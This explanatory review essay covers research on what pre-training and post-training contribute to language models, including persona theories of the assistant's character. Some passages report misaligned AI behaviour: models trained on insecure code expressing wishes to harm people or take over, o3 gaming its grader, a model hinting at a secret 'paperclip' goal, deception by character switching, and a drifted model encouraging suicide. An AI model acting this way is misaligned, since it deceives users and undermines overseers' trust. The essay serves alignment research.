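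The team combined a large base model with the changes from a small tuned one, and also tried the reverse. They used three families of models. Llama 2 had been through RLHF, and the others only through SFT. The team used GPT-4 to look for factual errors in the replies and to estimate how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. The large base model with small-scale tuning closed nearly 70% of the accuracy gap between a small tuned model and a large one. The reverse combination mainly improved helpfulness.

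This experiment gives the most direct support, among the early ones, to the usual division of labour between the two phases. It does not fully separate their effects, however, because "large-scale tuning" here means tuning a larger model, not using more feedback, and what a large model learns from tuning depends on its own pre-training. The fact-checking was also rough. On a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4 and human checkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained an error. When the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, they judged GPT-4 to be right in about three-quarters of them.

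### What does it mean to have an ability already?

Critics took the hypothesis to make a stronger prediction, that if a base model already has an ability, a little fine-tuning should bring it to its best score. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Raghavendra and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that scores on many tasks kept rising as they added fine-tuning data. Lambert similarly objected in 2025 that good performance often takes a great deal of post-training. Both concluded that the hypothesis is at best incomplete.

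The two sides were partly arguing about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model to get a given score out of it. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define:

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it may also use the model

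They call these lengths task complexity. In these terms, the hypothesis is that the first length is large and the second is small for many useful tasks.

Suppose a task is to name the capitals of 200 countries, and each entry in a lookup table takes 20 bytes. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the few lines of code that every program needs.) Without a model, scoring 95% takes 190 entries, or 3,800 bytes. A base model often responds to a bare question with another question, but one 50-byte example in the prompt might bring it to 95%. A perfect score would take another 200 bytes, for table entries covering the ten capitals that the model gets wrong. A post-trained model answers without an example.

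| Target score | No model | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,800 bytes | 50 bytes | 0 bytes |
| 100% | 4,000 bytes | 250 bytes | 200 bytes |

Both sides can be right under this definition, because a short program can produce most of the improvement, while the last few points of performance take much more information.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers could only look for short ones. Each program contained compressed prompt examples, compressed fine-tuning data, or a small set of extra weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 545 bytes raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

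Getting the best score from a base model usually took a far longer program. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 needed about 600 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for a test of following precise instructions. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of a complete new set of weights. After post-training, neither model gained much from a program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. In effect, post-training had moved the contents of the long program into the weights.

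The developers of both models had included training material for these two tests in post-training, which may explain part of the drop. Besides shortening the program, post-training raised SmolLM3's best score in mathematics from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program that the researchers tried, of any length, brought the base model close to the higher score.

The definition also ignores how long a program runs. DeepMind's AlphaZero played board games against itself and became better at them than any person. A program containing only the rules of chess and the training procedure would be short, but nobody would say that the rules already contained the skill. A short program can mean that the ability was in the model all along, or that the computer worked it out while the program was running. The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the program that checks the answers may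 be tiny and the training very long.

### Solving a problem within k attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Besides the usual score, they gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

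pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50%, because it never solves the second problem.

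The team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but base models caught up and then did better when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

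When the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that it had solved, they found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

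The objective does not reward the loss of rare solutions. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula for the ideal policy raises the chance of success on every problem that the starting model ever solves. But a real run adjusts one set of weights for all problems, and a problem on which every attempt fails provides no signal. Habits that increase reward on easier problems can therefore displace the rare solutions to harder ones.

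Yue and colleagues got a different result when a model imitated a stronger one. They compared a 7-billion-weight base model with a version fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The fine-tuned version did better however many attempts the models were given. So the second phase can add abilities when it trains the model on text that demonstrates them. This also counts against the strongest reading of the hypothesis from Zhou and colleagues. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion about reinforcement learning to the methods of the time, and left open whether much longer training would give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

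### When training finds something new

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recounts a counterexample that Yuan and colleagues produced later in 2025. They taught a model simple functions such as f and g one at a time, but never the combination f(g(x)). The model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Qu tested when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 72915 gives 29157 and then 59157. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and the model received a reward only if every step was right. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, on 150 new problems.

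| Training before reinforcement learning | One attempt: before → after | 64 attempts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F alone | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

The model in the second row carried out each operation perfectly but learned nothing, because it never solved a whole problem and so never earned a reward. With 100 combined examples it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then greatly increased how many problems it could solve even when allowed 64 attempts, which counts as a gain in ability by the standard of Yue and colleagues.

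After learning F and G separately, Google's Gemma-3-1B also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it solved about half of them. The training logs show that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough to start from. The ability looked new on the test problems, but on the training problems Gemma had already shown it in perhaps one of every 20,000 attempts. When successes are this rare, whether reinforcement learning appears to add an ability or bring one out depends on how many attempts are made beforehand.

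These were toy problems for very small models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied both phases in chess, a richer setting where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before moving. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions.

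On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. The researchers describe the correct moves as "nearly absent" beforehand, which overstates their rarity. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so the average move has a probability of about 3%, and a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time. The finding shows that training does more than exaggerate existing preferences, but it is compatible with the view that the model could already produce the correct moves if given enough attempts.

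The same study found that pre-training largely determines how much reinforcement learning can achieve. Models that predicted human games better after pre-training solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion weights on mathematical text and then on mathematics problems.

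### Agents before post-training

Working as an agent seems the clearest example of something a text predictor could not do. An agent that repairs software must find the right file, change it, run tests, respond to failures and decide when it has finished. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models can do this, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software.

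The researchers presented the job to the base model as a document to continue. The document was a log of an agent at work. Its first three steps came from another model's attempt, and the researchers checked that they did not reveal the solution. The base model wrote the next thought and command, then a program ran the command, added the output to the log and asked the model to continue. If a model repeated itself or tried to finish without changing anything, it got one hint.

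The table compares two base models with their post-trained versions.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the fault in one attempt | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid change to the code | 70.0% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
| Tested its work | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Made another valid change after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
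| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |

The base models already did most of the individual steps, but they were much worse at recovering from a failed test and finishing the job. Given eight attempts, Qwen's base model repaired 56.2% of the faults, more than its post-trained version repaired in one. MiMo's base model repaired 59.4%, well short of the 74.0% its post-trained version repaired on the first attempt. The post-trained models ran in the standard software for agents, without the opening steps, so these differences are only a rough measure of what post-training contributed.

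The format can also make a base model seem incapable. On a sample of 100 faults, Qwen's base model succeeded 33% of the time when the log used headings and simple tags, but 4% of the time when everything had to be in JSON, a strict data format.

But these base models differ greatly from GPT-3. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model through five stages of training, all before post-training. By the end of the second stage, which included questions and instructions, 97% of the model's commands were valid, but it repaired only 10% of the faults. In the third stage, the developers added much longer texts and records similar to an agent's work, and the share of faults repaired rose to 27%. The model learned much of the workflow by predicting text, which is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the developers had chosen that text for this purpose.

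### When people are the judges

The experiments on reasoning used rewards from an automatic check rather than from people. RLHF also needs some early successes, because that need comes from how the model learns, regardless of who judges its replies. This is a minor obstacle for everyday helpfulness. SFT makes helpful replies common before reinforcement learning begins, so RLHF mostly has to amplify them.

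Human feedback is less likely to produce discoveries like Gemma's, because it is a poor guide to abilities that are both rare in the model and hard for people to check. Before training, Gemma made 128,000 attempts at the practice problems, and perhaps a handful were right. An exact checker rewards only those. A judge that wrongly approved 1% of the failures would also reward about 1,280 wrong attempts, and the model would learn mainly from them. InstructGPT's reward model failed to match labellers' preferences on more than a quarter of pairs, and labellers can't reliably reward a solution they can't follow.

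The direct evidence on RLHF suggests that it adds little knowledge. The Llama 2 results of Lin and colleagues and of Mitchell and colleagues support this, as does GPT-4's average exam score, which RLHF hardly changed. However, Llama 2 chat had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so neither Llama 2 study isolates the effect of human preferences.

Gains on TruthfulQA are harder to classify as either a new ability or one brought out from pre-training. Nearly all of InstructGPT's large gain on this test came from reinforcement learning, and adjusting a base model's last layer does not fully reproduce the effect of tuning. The gain therefore seems to be more than a change in style, but it need not involve new facts. A model that has read both a popular misconception and its correction can improve by giving the correction more often. The rankings used to train InstructGPT held too little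 information to correct many individual errors, but enough to teach a general preference for what is true over what people often say.

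## Where does the assistant's character come from?

A finished chatbot has manners, tastes and scruples that stay fairly steady across conversations, and people tend to think of them as a character. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic attribute much of this character to pre-training, although it is usually attributed to RLHF. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines its personality, beliefs and goals.

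On this account, the Assistant is something like a character in a story, and the network produces the story. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about the character's beliefs and wishes, even if it is doubtful that the network has any. Their theory is mainly about behavior, unlike the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The idea predates its name. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely writer, and that these inferences shape what the model writes next. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators. In this analogy, the network is like the laws of physics, which have no goals, and the characters it simulates are like the creatures living under those laws, some of which do have goals.

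In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot never picks one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so each answer narrows the set of possible objects. They suggested that a model keeps a range of characters open in the same way, and that the conversation gradually narrows it. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist stressed that developers had at first specified very little about the assistant, so models filled in the character partly from what people had written about chatbots.

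### Insecure code

If post-training selects a character, training a model on one habit should also produce other habits that fit that character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though neither appeared in the training examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

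The persona selection model explains it as an update about what sort of character is speaking:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Suppose there are only three possible characters and the model sees two replies with insecure code that nobody asked for (these figures are invented).

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after two replies |
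|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Careless | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 79% |

A malicious character would also write threats, so threats become more likely too. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security lesson, all three characters might have written it 90% of the time. Multiplying each character's probability by 0.9 and rescaling would then leave the probabilities unchanged at 95%, 4% and 1%.

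Experiments support this. When researchers changed the prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code and trained on the same replies, the model did not become broadly malicious. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Højmark and colleagues mentioned it as a remedy for models that learn to cheat. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, rather than for real bullying, which teaches bullying.

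A simpler explanation of the insecure code result is that the network has some general measure of badness and the training increased it. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that fits either explanation. Misaligned behaviour became more common when they strengthened the feature and rarer when they weakened it. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training documents, so the training had used a feature the model already had.

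Other cases support the idea of a character more clearly. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. A general measure of badness can't explain that. Berglund and colleagues used ordinary text prediction, without rewards, to train a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

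### "Our ancestors"

Language models sometimes talk as if they were human, which Marks and colleagues take as a sign that the network builds the Assistant out of human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about what "our ancestors" needed and how "our bodies" react. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

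"Our ancestors" is weak evidence by itself, because people who write about evolution often use the phrase and a model could repeat it without simulating anyone. The blazer is harder to explain as repetition, since the model had to invent a detail that suited a person making a delivery.

In another example, researchers wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which was about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips". This goal is a common example in stories about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded it. The reply is no evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers' sentence had already implied one, but it suggests that the model gets its ideas of what an AI might want from such stories.

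Assistants also do things that few people would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and doing it badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone, because human-like replies support it and strange ones can be explained as poor performances. Evidence from inside the network is less open to this objection.

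### Traits inside the network

As a network processes text, each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Unlike the network's weights, the activations change with the text. Researchers can look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a topic or a trait, and check whether the same patterns exist before and after post-training.

One tool for comparing a base model with its post-trained version is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to Marks and colleagues, autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, so most features seem to keep their meaning. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern refusals, false information or the markers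 in a chat template. The researchers warn that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret, in which case current tools would miss much of what post-training adds.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes detected emotion in text equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, although post-training had rearranged how the activations represented it.

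Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, asked when traits such as evil and sycophancy first appear. They used copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at 17 points in pre-training. For "evil", each copy continued some texts about a character called Alex who intends harm, and others in which Alex is harmless. The persona vector was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. Adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes should make the text more evil.

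Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and even these early ones changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. The vectors shifted over time, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in such a large space score near 0. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

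Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to these vectors. SFT weakened only the effect of the rudeness vector. The next stage, DPO, which learns from preferences as RLHF does, weakened the effects of the vectors for evil and sycophancy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume".

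That view seems to understate the second phase. Any model that predicts fiction needs a representation of evil, so finding one early does not explain why the finished assistant is not evil. Much of what people mean by an assistant's character is how strong each trait is, so adjusting those strengths is a large part of shaping it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), values that developers had built into a persona during pre-training affected behaviour mostly after post-training.

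### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant combines many traits. In research that Anthropic describes, a team studied how it relates to other characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most.

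In all three models, this direction closely matched the difference between the Assistant and the average of the other roles. The team named this difference the Assistant Axis. Evaluators, consultants and analysts were near the Assistant's end, while ghosts, hermits and leviathans were at the other.

All three models had been trained extensively to be the Assistant, so the team checked whether post-training had created this axis. They extracted it from the base versions of some of the models and found that it looked very similar. In the base models, the Assistant's end was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. So pre-training had already separated helpful professionals from other characters, and post-training could use the distinction. But unlike a coach, the Assistant calls itself an AI, follows a developer's rules and turns down certain requests. The axis shows which kinds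 of characters the Assistant came from, but not how much of its role was added in post-training.

The team also changed activations along the axis. When they pushed models away from the Assistant, some models invented human names, life stories and years of professional experience, and a stronger push sometimes produced mystical prose whatever the prompt. Models pushed toward the Assistant resisted more often in a test of 1,100 attempts to get harmful replies by assigning them a role. A gentler method, activation capping, intervenes only when activations leave their normal range along the axis. It roughly halved the rate of harmful replies without lowering scores on tests of ability.

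Models also drift along the axis without anyone pushing them. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code, but moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama ended up acting as a user's romantic companion and encouraging thoughts of suicide, but with capping it did not. Post-training had made the Assistant the default character, but a long conversation could still shift the model towards another.

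### Reading a hidden character with a base model

If the Assistant's character is made from material in the base model, the base model should be able to recognise characters from small habits of writing. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested this with Olmo 3 7B:

1. Amram told the post-trained model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave advice on everyday temptations, such as what to do about getting too much change in a shop.
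2. Filters removed every answer that was harmful or hinted at the secret.
3. The base model calculated how probable each remaining answer was in a transcript headed by a description of a secretly harmful assistant, and again under a neutral heading.

The score for an answer x is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

Λ(x) = log P(x | harmful heading) − log P(x | neutral heading)

One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores for 30 answers. The total was higher for the secretly harmful model than for the same model without the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram instead showed the post-trained model both candidate instructions and asked which had produced the answers, it was right only 36% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time.

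The base model might only have detected the presence of a secret instruction, so Amram compared the harmful model with one secretly instructed to become the user's closest friend. The base model still ranked them correctly 88% of the time. The method failed when models with the same two secrets wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice, scoring 52%, but it scored 96% on numbers from models told to love owls or trains.

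The result confirms a prediction that few people would have made without the theory. A base model and its post-trained version evidently share many associations between a character and its choice of words. But in this experiment a prompt supplied the hidden character, so the result doesn't settle whether training on thousands of ratings only selects a character. The changes that training makes to the network are more direct evidence on that question.

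### What post-training changes in the network

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a minority of a model's weights. This is weak support for selection, because the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much the behaviour has changed. A large new mechanism might be expected to need more changes, but a tenth of a 7-billion-weight model is still 700 million weights, and the steering experiments changed a model's conduct drastically without altering any weights.

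Post-training changes different layers in different models. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) compared the last layers of two small models before and after post-training by finding groups of tokens that the layer treats alike. In Gemma-2-2B, the groups were practically identical, so its new behaviour must come from earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some groups of brackets and punctuation had turned into groups of words from several languages.

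Comparing copies of a model saved after each stage of training can show when a change happens. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked for the task that went with one name. The base model failed 194 times out of 400. It failed 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. A probe that read the right answer from the activations improved from 79% to 95% at SFT and then levelled off.

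So imitation during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced most of the improvement, and also most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think. But the task tests memory rather than character, and SFT left fewer failures for the later stages to correct. The comparison also can't show whether SFT mattered because of its loss function, its data or its position as the first stage.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured what language models represent internally separately from what they answer. Six base models and their post-trained versions classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Probes of their internal representations distinguished the two kinds of text well, and almost perfectly for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often no better than chance, and post-training made them worse on average, with a decline in 14 of 18 comparisons.

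To find where this happened, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, a method called model stitching. The table shows the results for Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model with 32 layers, as the chance that the model rates an AI-written summary as more AI-like than a human-written one. These chances are converted from the study's sensitivity scores.

| Version of Apertus | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
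|---|---|
| Base model | 62% |
| After SFT | 49% |
| First 8 layers from the base model, the rest after SFT | 66% |
| First 8 layers after SFT, the rest from the base model | 36% |

The first eight layers determined the result. The upper layers would have determined it if SFT had only changed how the network phrases its answer at the end. One hybrid did worse than either original, so stitching itself causes some disturbance, but results from a second model also pointed to the early layers.

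Laubrock then ran both versions on the same prompt and copied activations from one to the other at chosen words (activation patching). Halfway through the network, copying the base model's activations for the summary into the SFT version left the figure almost unchanged at 47%. Copying those for the question and answer cue after the summary raised it to 61%, nearly the base model's level. By that depth, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text when processing the question. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the summary also contributed.

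Post-training can also improve this use of information. In every model, probes could detect whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, yet several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them. In another experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether news articles were AI-written to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became the opposite of correct on chat messages, where the signs of AI writing are different.

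These results fit a theory in which post-training reuses what the network learned in pre-training. Like Amram's results, they also show that a network can contain information that the assistant's answers do not reflect, so asking the assistant what it knows or intends is an unreliable way to find out what is in the network.

### An agent behind the character, or none

Even if post-training refines a character, the character might not explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an agent with its own goals that plays the Assistant because doing so is useful. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters that run on it.

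Post-trained models often behave like simulators outside a conversation. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with technical data from a programming notebook, as a base model might. An agent with stable goals would presumably leave some trace of them in such text, though it might not if it were hiding them.

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the view that the model is a pure simulator. A user's message proposed to flip a coin and give the model a simple probability problem if it landed heads, or a request for a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. The model gave "heads" an 88% probability and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred,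 while its base model stayed near even odds.

A neutral simulator of users should not favour heads. The result fits an agent that steers towards what it wants, but Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits may have spread to all the text that the network generates. Because the model favoured exactly what the Assistant would favour, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

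An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user although neither character is lying, so studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

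### Goals that no character had

Long reinforcement learning might also create goals that don't come from the training text. The board-game program AlphaZero started with random weights and learned without human games, so any goals it pursues can't have come from a character.

Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse existing characters rather than build new ones, because pre-training has already taught them to simulate people pursuing many different goals, and gradient descent tends to adapt what is there. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The argument is weaker when the training tasks are unlike anything a person does, or when training goes on long enough to build something new. It did not seem to them that their theory predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they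 think it could become much less useful.

Reinforcement learning appears to move a network away from its starting point. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that over a public run that trained Olmo 3 on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 86% to 71%, while newly fitted probes fell only to 79%. The activations had changed enough to make the old probe a poor fit. This result concerns how the network represents a list of pairs and does not show whether its goals changed.

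Late in its training, o3 kept or broke a promise largely according to what it had learned about its grader. This reward-seeking could be a new goal that training created, but it could also be a character the model learned from pre-training text, which includes many students who work only for marks.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same model different characters and see whether it keeps pursuing the grader's approval. They might have it write as the Assistant, as a clerk who doesn't care about marks, and as the author of a document with no AI in it. If a simulator is producing a character, the model should stop pursuing approval when the character changes. If it pursued approval as every character, and gave up things each character wanted to get that approval, an agent behind the character would be the better explanation. The goal should also be one the Assistant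 does not have, since otherwise leakage could explain the result, as in the coin experiment.

Researchers could then use copies of the model saved during training to trace where the goal came from. If the base model already had the goal as a trait of some character, and the same internal features controlled it before and after training, then training would have selected it. If the goal instead appeared only during reinforcement learning, grew as that training continued, and depended on features absent from the base model, the persona selection model would not cover it.

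## Why does human feedback come second, and could good behaviour be taught earlier?

Without pre-training, a network starts with random weights and produces random text, which almost never contains anything worth rewarding. This makes language much harder to learn from rewards alone than some other tasks. The simulated robot that learned a backflip from 900 human comparisons, for example, began by moving at random.

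### Rewarding noise

An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance of picking the right first token is one in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. The chance of writing one particular sentence of 20 tokens is:

(10⁻⁵)²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰

A question usually has many acceptable answers, but even if there were 10⁴⁰ of them, an untrained model would need about 10⁶⁰ attempts to produce one, so labellers would spend their time comparing random text.

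Labellers could still have preferences between an untrained model's outputs, say for a string that happened to contain "the cat". A robot can build on that kind of partial success, since one random twitch may lift it slightly higher than another. But labellers who rewarded stray English words would be teaching the model English by hand, and training on web text does that far faster. There would also be no pre-trained model from which to build the reward model.

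Pre-training makes good replies much more likely, so labellers have something to choose between. If a model gives each token of a good 20-token reply a probability of 80%, it writes that exact reply about once in 87 attempts, and it may well write some other good reply instead.

People also can't rate a model's replies until the model has written some. OpenAI could not have collected ratings of GPT-4o's flattery before GPT-4o existed. Developers can include general lessons about behaviour in the pre-training text, but they can't use it to correct faults that nobody has seen yet.

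### How good must the starting model be?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical answer for best-of-N sampling, a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. The model writes N replies to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Write G for the probabilities with which an ideal writer would give each reply and Q for the model's. The coverage profile is then:

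Cov_N = the chance that G(reply) / Q(reply) ≥ N, for a reply drawn from G

It is the share of good replies that the model produces at least N times too rarely. Despite the name, a low value is better.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 questions have one good reply each. The model gives that reply a probability of at least 5% on 90 of the questions and one in a million on the other ten. For N = 100, the profile is 10%. With 100 attempts per question, the model finds the good reply at least 99.4% of the time on the 90 questions and almost never on the other ten, so it fails on about 10% overall. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile and the failure rate match in general, up to a constant factor. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

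Pre-training minimises loss, which can be a poor guide to coverage. The loss is an average over all the text, while coverage depends on the replies to which the model gives very little probability. When the team trained small models to find paths through graphs, the models' divergence from the true distribution kept falling, but their coverage sometimes got worse. The model with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

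Even so, predicting text tends to produce good coverage, and the main theorem explains why. Making a reply N times too rare adds log N to the loss whenever that reply appears in the training text. A model that did this to many replies would fit the text noticeably worse than an available alternative, so training would not produce it. The replies that remain uncovered are mostly too rare to matter much. If one reply in a thousand is of some unusual kind and a sample of 500 contains none, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives that kind a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite even though it covers 99.9% of what people write.

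The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights would reproduce the text's probabilities exactly, and that the text already contains good replies reasonably often. A model trained only on quizzes could cover its text perfectly and still be a very poor starting point for an assistant. The proofs also concern best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues say that the need for coverage in reinforcement learning itself is "less well understood".

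### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, take up reinforcement learning directly, in a much simplified setting. Policy gradients are the kind of update that RLHF uses. For prompts where the base model writes the correct reply with probability α, the number of replies that the grader must check is roughly:

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

Here ε is the error rate the developer will accept, and γ measures how clearly the right token can be distinguished from the wrong ones. If the base model gets the reply right once in 100 attempts, 1/α is 100. If it does no better than chance on the 20-token sentence above, 1/α is 10¹⁰⁰.

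This creates a "base model barrier". Reinforcement learning can train a model to reliably give a correct reply that the base model only sometimes writes. But to push the overall error rate well below what pre-training achieved, it has to succeed on prompts where the base model is hardly better than random. On those prompts, the number of checks needed can grow exponentially with the length of the reply. In the worst case, no method that learns only from whether complete replies are right can avoid this.

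A grader that checks the reply after every token removes the exponential growth. It works like a combination lock that clicks when each dial is right, instead of one that only opens when all of them are. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the worst case falls from 10¹⁰⁰ to 2 million, ignoring the factor of γ² in both.

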